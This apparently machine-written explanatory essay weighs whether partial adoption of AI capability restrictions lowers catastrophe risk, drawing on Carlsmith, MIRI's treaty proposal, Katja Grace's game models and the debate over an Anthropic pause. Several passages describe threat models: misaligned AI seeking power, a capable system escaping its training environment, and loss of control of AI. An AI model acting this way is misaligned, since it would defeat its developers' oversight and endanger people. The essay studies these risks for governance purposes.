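# Whether partial adoption of AI capability restrictions reduces risk in proportion or hardly at all

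## What partial restriction is and how its effect can be measured

Capability restrictions are limits that an AI developer accepts on how capable its systems become, how fast they improve, or which of them it releases. Their supporters mostly worry that a very capable system will turn out to be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend, and that it will gain enough power to cause a catastrophe. Adoption is partial when only some of the developers able to build such a system accept the limit. Its effect is harder to judge than that of universal adoption, and people disagree sharply about it. Some think each developer that accepts the limit removes its own share of the risk. Others think the risk barely falls until the last developer joins. Still others think partial adoption increases the risk, because careful developers fall behind and careless ones take the lead.

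All of these views start from the idea that a weaker system is safer. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, developed this idea in some detail in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at roughly 5%, and a year later raised it to more than 10%.

### Why a weaker system is easier to keep safe

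Carlsmith considers a system that beats the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. The system also makes and carries out plans, and has a fairly accurate picture of what gaining power over people would get it. Power helps with almost any objective, so if the system's objectives are wrong, it has a reason to seek power that nobody meant it to have. Developers can try to prevent this by shaping the system's objectives, controlling its circumstances, or limiting what it can do.

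Unlike fixing an AI system's objectives, limiting its capabilities can work while the objectives are still wrong. Carlsmith gives two reasons. People can more easily anticipate and correct the behaviour of a less capable system. Such a system would also have a harder time getting, keeping and using power, so it has more to gain from cooperating with humans and accepting what they give it. His example is a contractor who cares only about his own income. An employer can safely hire him as long as the employer keeps him away from the company's bank account and the law makes theft too risky. These precautions depend on the contractor being a poor hacker. If he were a brilliant one, they might fail without anyone noticing, even though his motives were the same.

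A restriction can apply to only some of a system's capabilities. A system skilled at one kind of scientific research, but not at hacking, persuasion, investing or military strategy, looks much less dangerous than a general one and might be about as good at curing cancer. Carlsmith puts only limited weight on this idea. A specialist in biology could still design a virus, and buyers often prefer one general assistant to many narrow ones. Training methods may also push developers towards generality, as with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which learned broadly from text before anyone tuned it for particular jobs. And a system that keeps learning on the job may develop capabilities beyond the limits its developer set.

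Carlsmith's main worry about this route is that there are likely to be strong incentives to scale up the most capable systems. A safety method that works only below some level of capability therefore risks becoming obsolete as soon as the state of the art passes that level. The one way out he sees is to use the limited, still manageable systems to find a method that works at higher levels. He says this might fail because those systems may not produce an adequate plan. Developers would then build somewhat stronger systems, which may not produce one either, and continue until they reach or pass the limit of what they can control.

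Much of the pressure comes from competition. Time spent on safety can't be spent on capability, so a developer that would rather be careful may accept more risk to keep its place, which gives its rivals a reason to do the same. More and more developers will also become able to build dangerous systems, and even if most are cautious, some plausibly won't be. Carlsmith doesn't treat this outcome as inevitable. Drug companies also race to be first, but they have not raced to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulation, liability and the market keep minimum standards high enough.

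Carlsmith's later essay *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025) describes the same problem by placing all AI systems on a single scale of capability, which he admits is a simplification. Each developer has one point on the scale for the most powerful systems it has built or deployed, and another for the most powerful systems it could build or deploy safely, which he calls its safety range. The goal is to keep what the developer has built within that range. Safety research extends the range, testing and forecasting show where it ends, and restraint stops the developer from going beyond it. *Against racing to AGI* (artificial general intelligence), a 2025 paper, builds on this picture and argues that testing loses much of its value if a developer that discovers it is about to leave its safety range has no way of stopping.

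When there are several developers, each has its own two points on the scale, so one developer can be well inside its range while another is far outside its own.

### What developers restrict, and how much of the field that covers

"Restriction" can mean at least three things, and they don't do the same work.

A cap on capability holds a developer's systems at or below some level. This comes closest to the argument of 2021, because the systems stay in the region where people can still predict and correct them. A cap can be permanent, but it need not be. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, prefers an arrangement in which the developer moves up a stage once it can show that the next stage is safe, with the restraint still in force at every later stage. (He now works at Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, and writes there only for himself.)

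A slower pace delays a developer's systems without limiting how capable they eventually become. Any safety benefit has to come from what people do with the delay or from the more gradual increase in capability.

Withheld release keeps a finished system from the public without restricting its development. Developers generally have better control over a system during training and testing than after deployment, so a failure before deployment should do less harm. But Carlsmith points out that a sufficiently capable system might break out of its training environment, which he calls unintentional deployment. The developer can also still use the system in-house, for instance to help build the next one. It may therefore keep its position in the race, which a developer that caps its systems eventually gives up.

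One developer can adopt any of these restrictions alone, or several can adopt them together. Carlsmith describes two options for a developer acting alone. It can "burn a lead", using up its head start over its nearest rival, or it can drop out of the race and accept that it will fall behind. A lead eventually runs out, and if a developer drops out, those still in the race continue to pose the danger it wanted to avoid. Carlsmith still thinks that even limited or temporary restraint can make a significant difference, and that a developer that drops out can put more of its resources into safety research for everyone.

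How much of the field a restriction covers depends on what is counted. Suppose two of five developers adopt the restriction. Coverage is 40% by number of developers, but it might be 80% by computing power if those two own most of the world's AI computing power. If one of the other three has built the most capable system, coverage at the frontier is zero. A headline such as "most of the industry has agreed to slow down" could refer to any of these measures.

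A restriction that covers 90% of computing power covers the frontier only for a while, because better algorithms let developers outside it catch up. Carlsmith uses a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. On that trend, a developer with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. The estimate ranges from 5 to 14 months per halving, so the developer with a tenth could take anywhere from under a year and a half to nearly four years. Carlsmith expects algorithmic progress to slow if a pause reduces the total amount of work on capabilities, though AI systems that do research could also speed it up.

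### The share of the full gain

To compare claims about partial adoption, it helps to have a number that doesn't depend on how dangerous anyone thinks AI is to begin with. The obvious candidate compares what partial adoption achieves with what the same restriction would achieve if everyone adopted it:

share of the full gain = (risk with no restriction − risk with partial adoption) / (risk with no restriction − risk with full adoption)

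"Risk" here means the probability of catastrophe from misaligned AI over some fixed period. The share is 0% when partial adoption doesn't change risk, and 100% when it reduces risk as much as a common rule that binds every developer to the same restriction. The share is negative when partial adoption makes risk higher than it would be with no restriction.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses the same fraction in a formal model of competing AI labs. When every lab races, each puts 50% of its resources into research, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If a common rule cuts every lab's share to 0.06%, nearly stopping research, the probability falls to 6%. If only one lab makes that cut, the probability falls to 57%. The single lab's cut therefore achieves (75 − 57) / (75 − 6), or about 26%, of the full reduction. The paper reports 27%, presumably from unrounded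 values.

The 57% already includes the other labs' response. In the model they slow down too, from 50% research to 35%. Real rivals might speed up instead. Either way, the figure for partial adoption should include their response, because assuming that nobody reacts would be unrealistic.

To state the rival answers exactly, let *n* be the number of developers able to build dangerous systems and *k* the number that abstain.

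- **Proportional:** the share is about *k*/*n*. Each developer that abstains removes roughly an equal part of the removable risk.
- **All or nothing:** the share stays near 0 for every *k* below *n*, then jumps to 100% when the last developer joins.
- **Counterproductive:** the share is below 0 for some or all values of *k* between 0 and *n*.

With five developers, the answers look like this. The last column shows the counterproductive answer in its strongest form.

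| Developers abstaining | Proportional | All or nothing | Counterproductive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 of 5 | 20% | near 0% | below 0% |
| 2 of 5 | 40% | near 0% | below 0% |
| 3 of 5 | 60% | near 0% | below 0% |
| 4 of 5 | 80% | near 0% | below 0% |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The two answers agree by definition in the top and bottom rows and differ only in the four between. If the risk is 75% when no developer abstains and 6% when all five do (figures borrowed from the model above), then the proportional answer implies a remaining risk of about 20% when four abstain. The all-or-nothing answer implies that the risk is still close to 75%, in which case those four developers have given up a great deal for very little reduction in risk.

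The actual effect may follow different columns at different values of *k*. For example, one abstaining developer might raise the risk slightly, while four might lower it a lot. The effect may also depend on which developers abstain, so the same *k* can give quite different shares. A share is hard to interpret without the coverage that produced it. A 27% share would be better than proportional if one developer in five abstained, but worse than proportional if one in three did.

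The fraction has three limits. First, it doesn't measure the absolute size of the reduction in risk. A share of 27% is about 19 percentage points of risk if full adoption would remove 69, but just over 2 points if full adoption would remove 8. Second, it assumes that the restriction would lower risk if everyone adopted it. If it wouldn't, the denominator is zero or negative and the fraction is meaningless. Third, it covers only the risk from misaligned AI. Carlsmith worries that some forms of restraint could concentrate power dangerously or give an advantage to authoritarian states, and a restriction could do either while the fraction stayed well above zero.

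People who argue about restraint often use other quantities, especially how many months it gains or how much it narrows the gap between developers. These are easier to picture than a probability, but they don't reliably change when the probability does.

One way to measure a partial restriction is by its length in months. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a lab that pauses for 12 months on its way to more capable systems. Pausing carries risk because the model the lab already has remains somewhat dangerous for as long as the lab holds it. The paper measures danger as cumulative hazard, the rate at which catastrophe may occur added up over time. A pause at the very start adds 0.028 of hazard during the wait and saves 0.201 afterwards. The net benefit shrinks as the start is delayed, reaching zero at month 12.8, and a pause of the same length that begins later raises the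 risk. The benefit of early pauses also depends on the assumption that danger grows only in proportion to the speed of progress. If it grows faster, a lab that hurries to catch up after its pause could undo some of the benefit.

The distance between developers can also mislead because it doesn't show whether the follower can build its next system safely. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader that starts six months ahead of its follower and pauses alone. The follower overtakes it after about 12 months, largely because the model is calibrated so that the follower catches up in 12 months. By then the gap between the two has closed, and the frontier advances again at the follower's pace, even if the leader stays paused for another year. The follower's ability to build its next system safely depends on a different gap, the one between what it has built and the edge of its own safety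 range. The leader's pause narrows that gap only if the follower learns something useful about safety in the meantime.

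## The case that partial restriction achieves almost nothing

The best-known defenders of the all-or-nothing answer are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its founders, made the case in TIME in March 2023. An open letter had just called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. Yudkowsky didn't sign it because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium with no exception for governments or militaries. He expected everyone on Earth to die if anyone built a sufficiently powerful AI under present conditions.

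In 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made that expectation the title of a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By "it" they mean artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, built with techniques anything like today's. MIRI's Technical Governance Team works on what governments could do about this. In May 2025 it published a research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. In November, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

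None of these texts numbers its premises, but the argument they share has four:

1. One unrestricted developer is enough for catastrophe.
2. If one developer stops, another will reach the same point.
3. The delay is too short for anyone to learn how to make the later system safe.
4. Rivals don't slow down in response.

Anyone who accepts all four should expect partial restriction to achieve very little, because the developer that abstains gives up its place and the catastrophe still happens somewhat later at another company.

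### The argument in its defenders' terms

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the treaty states the premise more cautiously than Yudkowsky did, calling catastrophe "the most likely outcome" if anyone, anywhere builds a superhuman AI with present methods. The outcome doesn't depend on who builds it, so reducing the number of developers helps very little if even one continues.

The governance team's own risk ratings fit this. Its agenda compares several possible futures, including one where private companies go on competing with little government interference and one where the US government tries to keep powerful AI from its rivals while it races to superintelligence in a single national project. The team rates the risk of losing control of AI as "High" in both. The scale has only three levels, so the two risks could still differ, but the team clearly doesn't think that concentrating the race in one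 project makes it safe.

Scher and colleagues reason about computing power in the same way. Some plans would monitor only newly made AI chips, on the grounds that these will soon far outnumber existing ones. The team objects that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not just their share of the total. By its figures, a cluster equivalent to 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips could reach the treaty's limit for a single training run, 10^24 operations, in about four months. That limit is deliberately low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about four times as many operations to train, and nobody knows how many a dangerous system would take. But as algorithms improve, a number of chips that is harmless now may become dangerous.

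Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China also paused, but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. A single American company would presumably gain less than six months by pausing, since some of its closest rivals are also American. These estimates are for catching up with the frontier of late 2025, and the team says it is unclear how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence. Developers could also catch up suddenly. When the transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrived, it cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven, which is roughly two years of ordinary progress.

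These delays are short compared with the time Yudkowsky thought safety could take. It took more than 60 years to get from the first proposals for artificial intelligence to the systems of 2023, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half as long. Six months is less than 2% of 30 years. He thought safety could take this long partly because engineers usually learn from failures, and he argued that the first serious failure of a superintelligence would kill the people who would have learned from it.

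The defenders say least about how rivals would respond. Scher and colleagues simply write that if only cautious actors stop, others "will continue the march toward superintelligence". They mention that Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI, has indicated he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him. In his TIME article, Yudkowsky described many AI researchers as reasoning the same way. They fear a catastrophe but think others would carry on if they quit, so they might as well keep going. He concluded that the rest of humanity should step in, because the industry can't solve this collective action problem by itself.

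### How far each premise can be weakened

The conclusion needs all four premises. If developers pose separate risks, each one that stops removes some risk. If nobody else can reach the same point, there is no later system to worry about. If the delay is long enough, the later system may be safe, and if rivals slow down enough, the delay may become long enough. But most of the premises can be much weaker than Yudkowsky's versions.

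The argument holds even if catastrophe is far from certain. Scher and colleagues often argue from a 10% chance of extinction, which they say is already unacceptable. Suppose there is a 10% chance that current methods produce a misaligned superintelligence whoever uses them. If they do, one developer is enough to cause the catastrophe, and if they don't, five developers are no more dangerous than one. Four of the five could drop out and the risk would still be 10%, because all the developers would fail for the same reason.

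A replacement only has to arrive before anyone knows how to build the system safely. If learning how takes thirty years, a two-year delay is hardly better than a six-month one. Rivals could also slow down somewhat. If they cut research from 50% to 35%, as the other labs do in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, and their speed fell in proportion, a six-month delay would become about eight and a half months.

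This whole argument assumes that safety will take decades, and that premise is much harder to weaken without losing the conclusion. If the time needed is equally likely to be anything up to thirty years, an extra six months raises the chance of being ready by less than 2 percentage points, but five extra years raise it by about 17. Short delays are worth more if safety is more likely to take a few years than a few decades. Scher and colleagues stress that experts disagree about how hard the problem is. They write that a pause of about five years "might reduce risk substantially", though it might also not be enough, so they do not claim that delays short of the full period achieve nothing.

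The most direct challenge to the decades estimate is the hope that AI systems will do the safety research themselves, producing in a few months what would otherwise take many years. OpenAI set up a team to pursue this and later disbanded it, and Scher and colleagues describe the approach as a key focus of Anthropic's alignment researchers. They doubt that it will work. The first systems able to help may not be capable enough to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. The systems might also be misaligned, and developers would then have to get useful work out of them despite that. Scher and colleagues grant that the approach might work if companies had a plan for it and were much more cautious than they are now, but argue that nobody should bet on it with so much at stake. Someone could agree with that and still think that an extra year of careful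 work would lower the risk.

### Whether insufficient means useless

One objection is that a measure can be insufficient and still lower the risk. Yudkowsky agreed with this in the TIME article, where he called the six-month moratorium "better than no moratorium" and "an improvement on the margin". He would have backed it if there had been a plan that six more months would complete, but he knew of none. He also thought that people hearing about the danger for the first time deserved to know how bad it was, and that a modest request would mislead them.

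Yudkowsky's point about plans is a reason to expect a small benefit. His point about honesty concerns what to ask for, not how much risk a pause would remove once developers agreed to it. It would matter if small requests made large ones harder to win, but he gives no evidence of that. The open letter also asked all labs to pause, so his concession is about a short pause by every lab. If only some labs paused, others could take their place.

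His colleagues on the governance team see more use in partial adoption. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* considers a halt that begins in the United States alone. The team doesn't expect this to be stable in the long term, because other countries would eventually build dangerous systems. But it could allow time to negotiate a global halt, and the real sacrifice involved would show other governments that the United States took the danger seriously. The team thinks a domestic pause may be enough at first if the American lead is large, but that China would have to be included if the lead is small or doesn't exist.

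The argument that partial restriction achieves almost nothing assumes that rivals don't respond to it. Suppose instead that an American pause did nothing by itself but raised the chance of a successful global halt by 10 percentage points. On average, it would achieve about a tenth of the gain from a global halt, even though the most likely outcome would still be that rivals caught up and the risk was unchanged. Whether partial restriction achieves "almost nothing" therefore depends on how likely other governments are to follow.

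None of these authors opposes partial steps in general. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online supplement to the book, separates laws that would be easier to pass now, and could serve as stepping stones, from harder proposals that would substantially address the problem. It adds that MIRI has much more to say about the harder ones. Scher and colleagues list steps governments could begin immediately, such as tracking AI chips, opening hotlines between American and Chinese officials, and funding research on verification. They also sketch a staged path to the treaty, in which the two countries would start with joint declarations and shared information and begin negotiating a ban on large training runs only in the third stage. Most of these early steps prepare for a restriction without limiting anyone's systems, so the team can support them and still believe that partial restriction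 achieves little.

The defenders don't demand unanimous consent either. In a note he added after publication, Yudkowsky wrote that a plan that needed every country to sign voluntarily would not be viable. A coalition of nuclear powers could instead stop a country that refused, if necessary by bombing its data centre, and he accepted some risk of nuclear retaliation. His precedent was Israel's 1981 airstrike on an unfinished Iraqi reactor. The treaty similarly provides for sanctions and other pressure first, and military action as a last resort. A country that withdrew would have to give twelve months' notice and would remain subject to the same measures. On this view, "all" means that no developer is free to build superintelligence, whether or not it agreed to stop.

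### The milder view in "Pacing the Frontier"

The governance team's main request in 2025 was for governments to build the legal and technical means to halt dangerous AI development worldwide, without having to use them straight away. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies made a similar request in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, later gave the number as 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

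The statement asks the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that are "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The reason it gives, in a sentence that Reece (2026) quotes, is that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight.

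The call for an international effort fits the view that no company or country can slow the field alone, so the signatories seem to share MIRI's worry about replacement. But someone could sign without believing that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, or that safety will take decades. Asking for the option to buy time makes most sense if the time would be useful, and MIRI is most pessimistic about whether it would be.

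Some press coverage went further than the request. Notebookcheck's headline, *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*, presented it as a call for a slowdown, although the article described tools for slowing AI if necessary. The headline of Fortune's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) called it a "slowdown plan". The request is only for tools, and it neither sets a date or level of capability at which anyone would have to use them nor commits any developer to a restriction.

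## The case that each abstaining developer lowers risk

People who expect partial restriction to help often begin by denying that AI development is an arms race. Katja Grace (2023), a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the long-term effects of AI, made this argument in TIME. In a classic arms race, both sides spend money on weapons and neither gains an advantage, but a side that stops spending loses, and at least one side could in theory get ahead and win. Grace argued that the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, in which case a side can lose by rushing.

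She compares the situation to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully. But one person thinks Bob might be about to sprint, and reasons that he can sprint more carefully than Bob, so he runs, and the ice may break under all of them.

In Grace's view, whether going slowly is best depends on how much safety it adds, how far one party's safety work lowers the risk for everyone, whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster, how much the danger rises when more parties speed up, and how others respond. One developer's restraint would achieve nothing only if slowing down added almost no safety, the developer's safety work were useless to its rivals, one more party speeding up added hardly any danger, and nobody else slowed down.

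### Games in which racing doesn't pay

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) had already tried out the idea in some small games. In one of them, two players each decide whether to build a powerful AI. A player who builds loses 1 unit. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which both players lose 10 units. If there is no disaster, a player who built alone takes 10 units from the other. If the rival holds back, a player loses 1 unit on average by building and nothing by holding back. If the rival builds, a player loses 6 units on average by building and 10 by holding back. Each player should therefore do whatever the other does.

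In an arms race, by contrast, building is always the better choice. But Grace's game doesn't support stopping alone, because the chance of disaster is 50% whether one player builds or both do, which is consistent with the all-or-nothing view.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) reaches a similar result with different payoffs. Once the chance of disaster is high enough, neither side gains by breaking an agreement not to build. The threshold is 10% if a disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good. In this model, too, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In a comment, the author considers the case where a loser's AI could also cause one. Pausing then makes sense at high enough chances of disaster, even if the other side keeps going, because a second AI adds its own danger.

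Grace also built a more complicated model, in which each player divides its effort between safety and capabilities and some of its safety work helps the other. In one case, she chose assumptions that seem to favor racing. Unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival puts everything into capabilities, and the rival is somewhat more likely to make poor use of success. A player who puts everything into safety gives up any chance of finishing first, but the rival gets half the benefit of that work. The player's best choice in the model is still to go as slowly as possible.

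Suppose that getting the rival halfway to full safety halves the chance of doom, from 7% to 3.5%, and that the chance would fall to zero if both players put everything into safety. One of the two players then achieves half the full gain, as the proportional answer predicts. But that result depends on the assumption that half of one player's safety work carries over to the other. If only a tenth did, the share would be 10%. The player also has to move its effort into safety research, which a cap on capabilities doesn't oblige a developer to do. Grace doubts that her models are very good and uses them only to show that the right speed isn't obvious.

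She also complains more broadly that people who worry about AI tend to treat any force that isn't zero as if it were unlimited. They dismiss a delay because it can't last forever, or a regulation because it won't stop every dangerous project. She thinks economic pressure is often weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. The example shows that a valuable technology can sit unused for a decade when the few people who might develop it do something else. We can't use it to estimate how long AI could be delayed, because companies are pursuing AI far more eagerly than anyone pursued penicillin in those years.

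Developers' eagerness to compete doesn't mean that competing is wise. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. Better information might change AI developers' minds if they are making that kind of mistake, but it probably won't if they have judged their interests correctly.

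### Four ways one developer's restraint could help

Each developer that abstains removes one source of danger. Any developer's systems could go wrong in their own way, for instance because of a mistake in training or a failure to notice that a system had escaped. If five developers each have a small, separate chance of causing a catastrophe, each one that stops removes about a fifth of the total risk, whether or not the others follow. The reduction is roughly proportional to the number abstaining, provided the developers are about equally dangerous and their failures are separate.

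**Abstaining can delay the first dangerous system.** If the leading developer abstains, the delay could be as long as its lead. A developer far behind the frontier wouldn't change the date by abstaining. If two developers are tied for the lead, neither gains much time by stopping alone, but both together might. The benefit therefore depends on which developers abstain, and each additional one doesn't add the same amount. The delay matters because, as Carlsmith puts it, safety progress takes time.

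Estimates of the delay vary widely. Scher and colleagues thought a Chinese company would catch up about six months after an American pause began. Others have guessed that if just Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind stopped, powerful AI might arrive five to ten years later, because the rest of the field mostly follows their lead. This guess depends on how well other developers would do without those three to follow, which nobody can currently test directly.

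Some of the delay could also disappear after the pause ends. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2023) wrote that a lasting global pause that also covered hardware could reduce risk significantly. He expected "more ambiguous impacts" if only the West paused its large training runs and chip production continued. Developers would have more hardware when they resumed, so they could catch up quickly, and some development would move to places with looser rules.

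One objection to the claim that a pause would push AI development elsewhere was that Silicon Valley is already among the laxest places on Earth for technology companies, so it's hard to see where development would go. The reply was that if the West paused, anywhere that didn't would be laxer, though it came with the concession that an American pause would slow AI development materially. It left open whether catch-up growth would undo 10%, 50% or 90% of the effect. If a pause initially delayed the field by 12 months, the lasting delay would be nearly 11 months, 6 months or just over one month, respectively. Some delay would remain in each case, although a month gained now may be worth less than a month gained later.

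**Rivals have less to copy.** Frontier developers help their competitors when they publish research or release products, and sometimes when information leaks. Many people were already experimenting with the method behind o1, OpenAI's 2024 model that reasons in writing before it answers, but other developers put large resources into it only after OpenAI showed that it worked. A leader that holds back might therefore slow companies that have not agreed to any restriction. Grace gives a precedent from the 1940s, when Leo Szilárd and other physicists arranged for journals to hold back nuclear research that could have helped Germany.

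This benefit also depends on who abstains and what they restrict. A company that mostly copies others has little to withhold, and a leader's secrecy matters less if another leader is about to make the same discovery. A company that caps its own systems but publishes its best ideas still helps its rivals. Keeping a finished model secret gives rivals less to copy, even if the company goes on using the model itself.

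**Other developers and governments change their minds.** Christiano hoped responsible scaling policies would have this effect. In such a policy, a developer states in advance which dangerous capabilities would make it pause unless better protections were ready. He thought one company's policy could make regulation more likely by showing officials what companies already do and making serious precautions look legitimate. He didn't think voluntary policies were enough. When he said very good ones could cut risk tenfold, he was assuming governments would coordinate internationally to regulate AI.

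An actual pause might be more persuasive than a policy, because the developer gives something up. Companies that warn about AI while building it are constantly asked why they are building it at all, and a company that had stopped would have a better answer. But there is no reason to expect the effect to grow in proportion to the number of developers that pause. The first pause might prompt a government to act, or four companies might pause without persuading anyone.

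### The proposal that Anthropic pause for three months

In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* discussed AI systems that design their own successors, and raised the possibility of a coordinated pause. Anthropic thought this would require agreement among several well-resourced frontier companies, rules for when the pause began and ended, and someone to oversee it. One company could pause immediately but would accomplish much less. "It would change who the front-runner is", Anthropic wrote (quoted in Dawn), without starting the wider deliberation it thought was missing. But *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) pointed out that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause, whereas a company that stops by itself doesn't need an agreement with its competitors.

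One critic answered that Anthropic was ignoring most of what a unilateral pause could do. The critic proposed that Anthropic stop developing capabilities for, say, three months, put all its resources into safety, and offer outsiders ways to verify this. Anthropic would also announce that there was now a significant risk of accidentally creating an uncontrollable AI, and ask other companies to join the pause.

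The critic expected this to put enormous pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose heads had both said, more or less, that they would stop if others did, and to give politicians a clear sign that the danger was real. Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies might carry on, but they were unlikely to catch up much in three months, and China's government had shown some willingness to regulate AI. The critic cited Mythos as evidence that restraint could prompt others to act. Anthropic had kept the model from general release earlier in the year because of its hacking abilities, and the head of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency responded by calling for a German AI safety institute.

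The proposal also argued against the idea that Anthropic must stay in front because it is more careful. It reasoned that if a clever enough AI can solve alignment, whichever company leads will use AI to do so, since no company wants to lose control of its own systems. If alignment is very hard, it makes little difference which company fails. This reasoning leaves out the case where Anthropic's lead would matter most, in which alignment is solvable but takes more care than some companies would choose.

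The replies were mostly sceptical of Anthropic pausing alone. Its refusal to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose seemed to have helped its business, but it is harder to see how stopping all work on better models would do the same. One reply was that a pause might work better later, when more researchers elsewhere shared the worry. Another was that a pause would be a one-time, irreversible move with a very low chance of leading to a global pause. A third was that it might even make a global pause less likely, because Anthropic could use its market share, talent and credibility to influence companies and governments if it kept developing better models.

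One sceptic also thought Mythos was a poor comparison, because Anthropic had withheld it over a specific danger that outsiders could understand. A pause over a general worry that ended three months later with little to show for it would send a weaker signal. This objection is strong against the proposal as written, but weaker against a pause that came with evidence. If Anthropic could show other developers that their models probably had the same fault as its own, they would have a reason to stop that didn't depend on admiring its sacrifice.

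### Putting numbers on staying in front

Neither the critic nor the sceptics said how likely a pause was to spread, or how much worse the next company would be. A participant in another forum exchange was more specific about a pause by the United States alone, and thought it could be bad only if alignment was basically easy and foreign developers didn't care about safety, would catch up quickly, and were unlikely to slow down in response. Only the quick catch-up seemed even roughly true to the participant.

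The same participant had made a simple model in which racing raises the chance that the United States builds powerful AI first from 70% to 75%, but lowers the chance of solving alignment from 50% to 25%. On these guesses, racing destroys about half the expected value of the future. Their opponent objected that the model compares racing with going more slowly, and that an indefinite pause would reduce the chance of finishing first to far below 70%. The opponent also denied that all four conditions were necessary and called the model superficial.

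The participant replied by asking the AI companies for their own calculation, and gave an example. The leading company might estimate a 30% chance of aligning AI with AI's help. It might also estimate that pausing alone would raise the chance of a global pause by only 3 percentage points, and that the next company had a 50% chance of attempting alignment with adequate care.

Suppose that a global pause always prevents catastrophe but won't happen unless the leader pauses first, and that a company that takes too little care always fails. If the leader stays in front, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 30%. If it pauses, there is a 3% chance that a global pause follows. Otherwise the next company takes over and succeeds 15% of the time, half the leader's rate. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is then 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.15, or about 17.6%. Pausing alone therefore raises the risk by about 12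 points, so it achieves about −18% of the 70-point reduction that a global pause would bring.

With these numbers, the leader should stay in front, but the result depends heavily on how careful the next company is. If that company is 50% likely to take adequate care, a pause by the leader would have to raise the chance of a global pause by nearly 18 percentage points to break even. If it is 90% likely, about 4 points would be enough.

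The calculation leaves out several possible benefits of pausing, including a delay in the first dangerous system, safety research by the company that paused, and one fewer source of danger. With a 50% chance that the next company takes adequate care, pausing is the better choice only if these benefits together reduce risk by more than 12 percentage points.

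## The case that partial restriction can raise risk

When one company stops alone, the companies that carry on may be more dangerous without it. Some people who make this argument would support a restriction that bound everyone, and some want the leader to pause later rather than now. They worry that a partial restriction could put a less careful developer in the lead, use up time the leader will need later, or let unused computing power accumulate and cause a sudden jump in capabilities when the restriction ends.

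### A less careful developer takes the lead

Suppose the developer with the best safety practices also has the most capable models, and it stops building better ones. Its rivals continue, and after some months one of them passes it. The most capable model now comes from a company that takes less care, and that company is the most likely to build the first dangerous system. The developer that stopped can also do less to help, because its researchers can no longer study the most capable models.

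One critic of pausing expects that if only some countries restrict AI, the researchers who care least about safety will take jobs with labs in unrestricted countries, perhaps working remotely. Governments there might also invest more in AI while they have a chance to get ahead.

Anthropic changed its own safety policy because of this kind of reasoning. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that unconditional pledge. Anthropic explains that the total risk depends on every developer. If one paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic says this situation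 hasn't arisen yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic had presented some of those industry-wide recommendations as its own commitments in the old policy.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, defined as those that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. For now, Anthropic's test is whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

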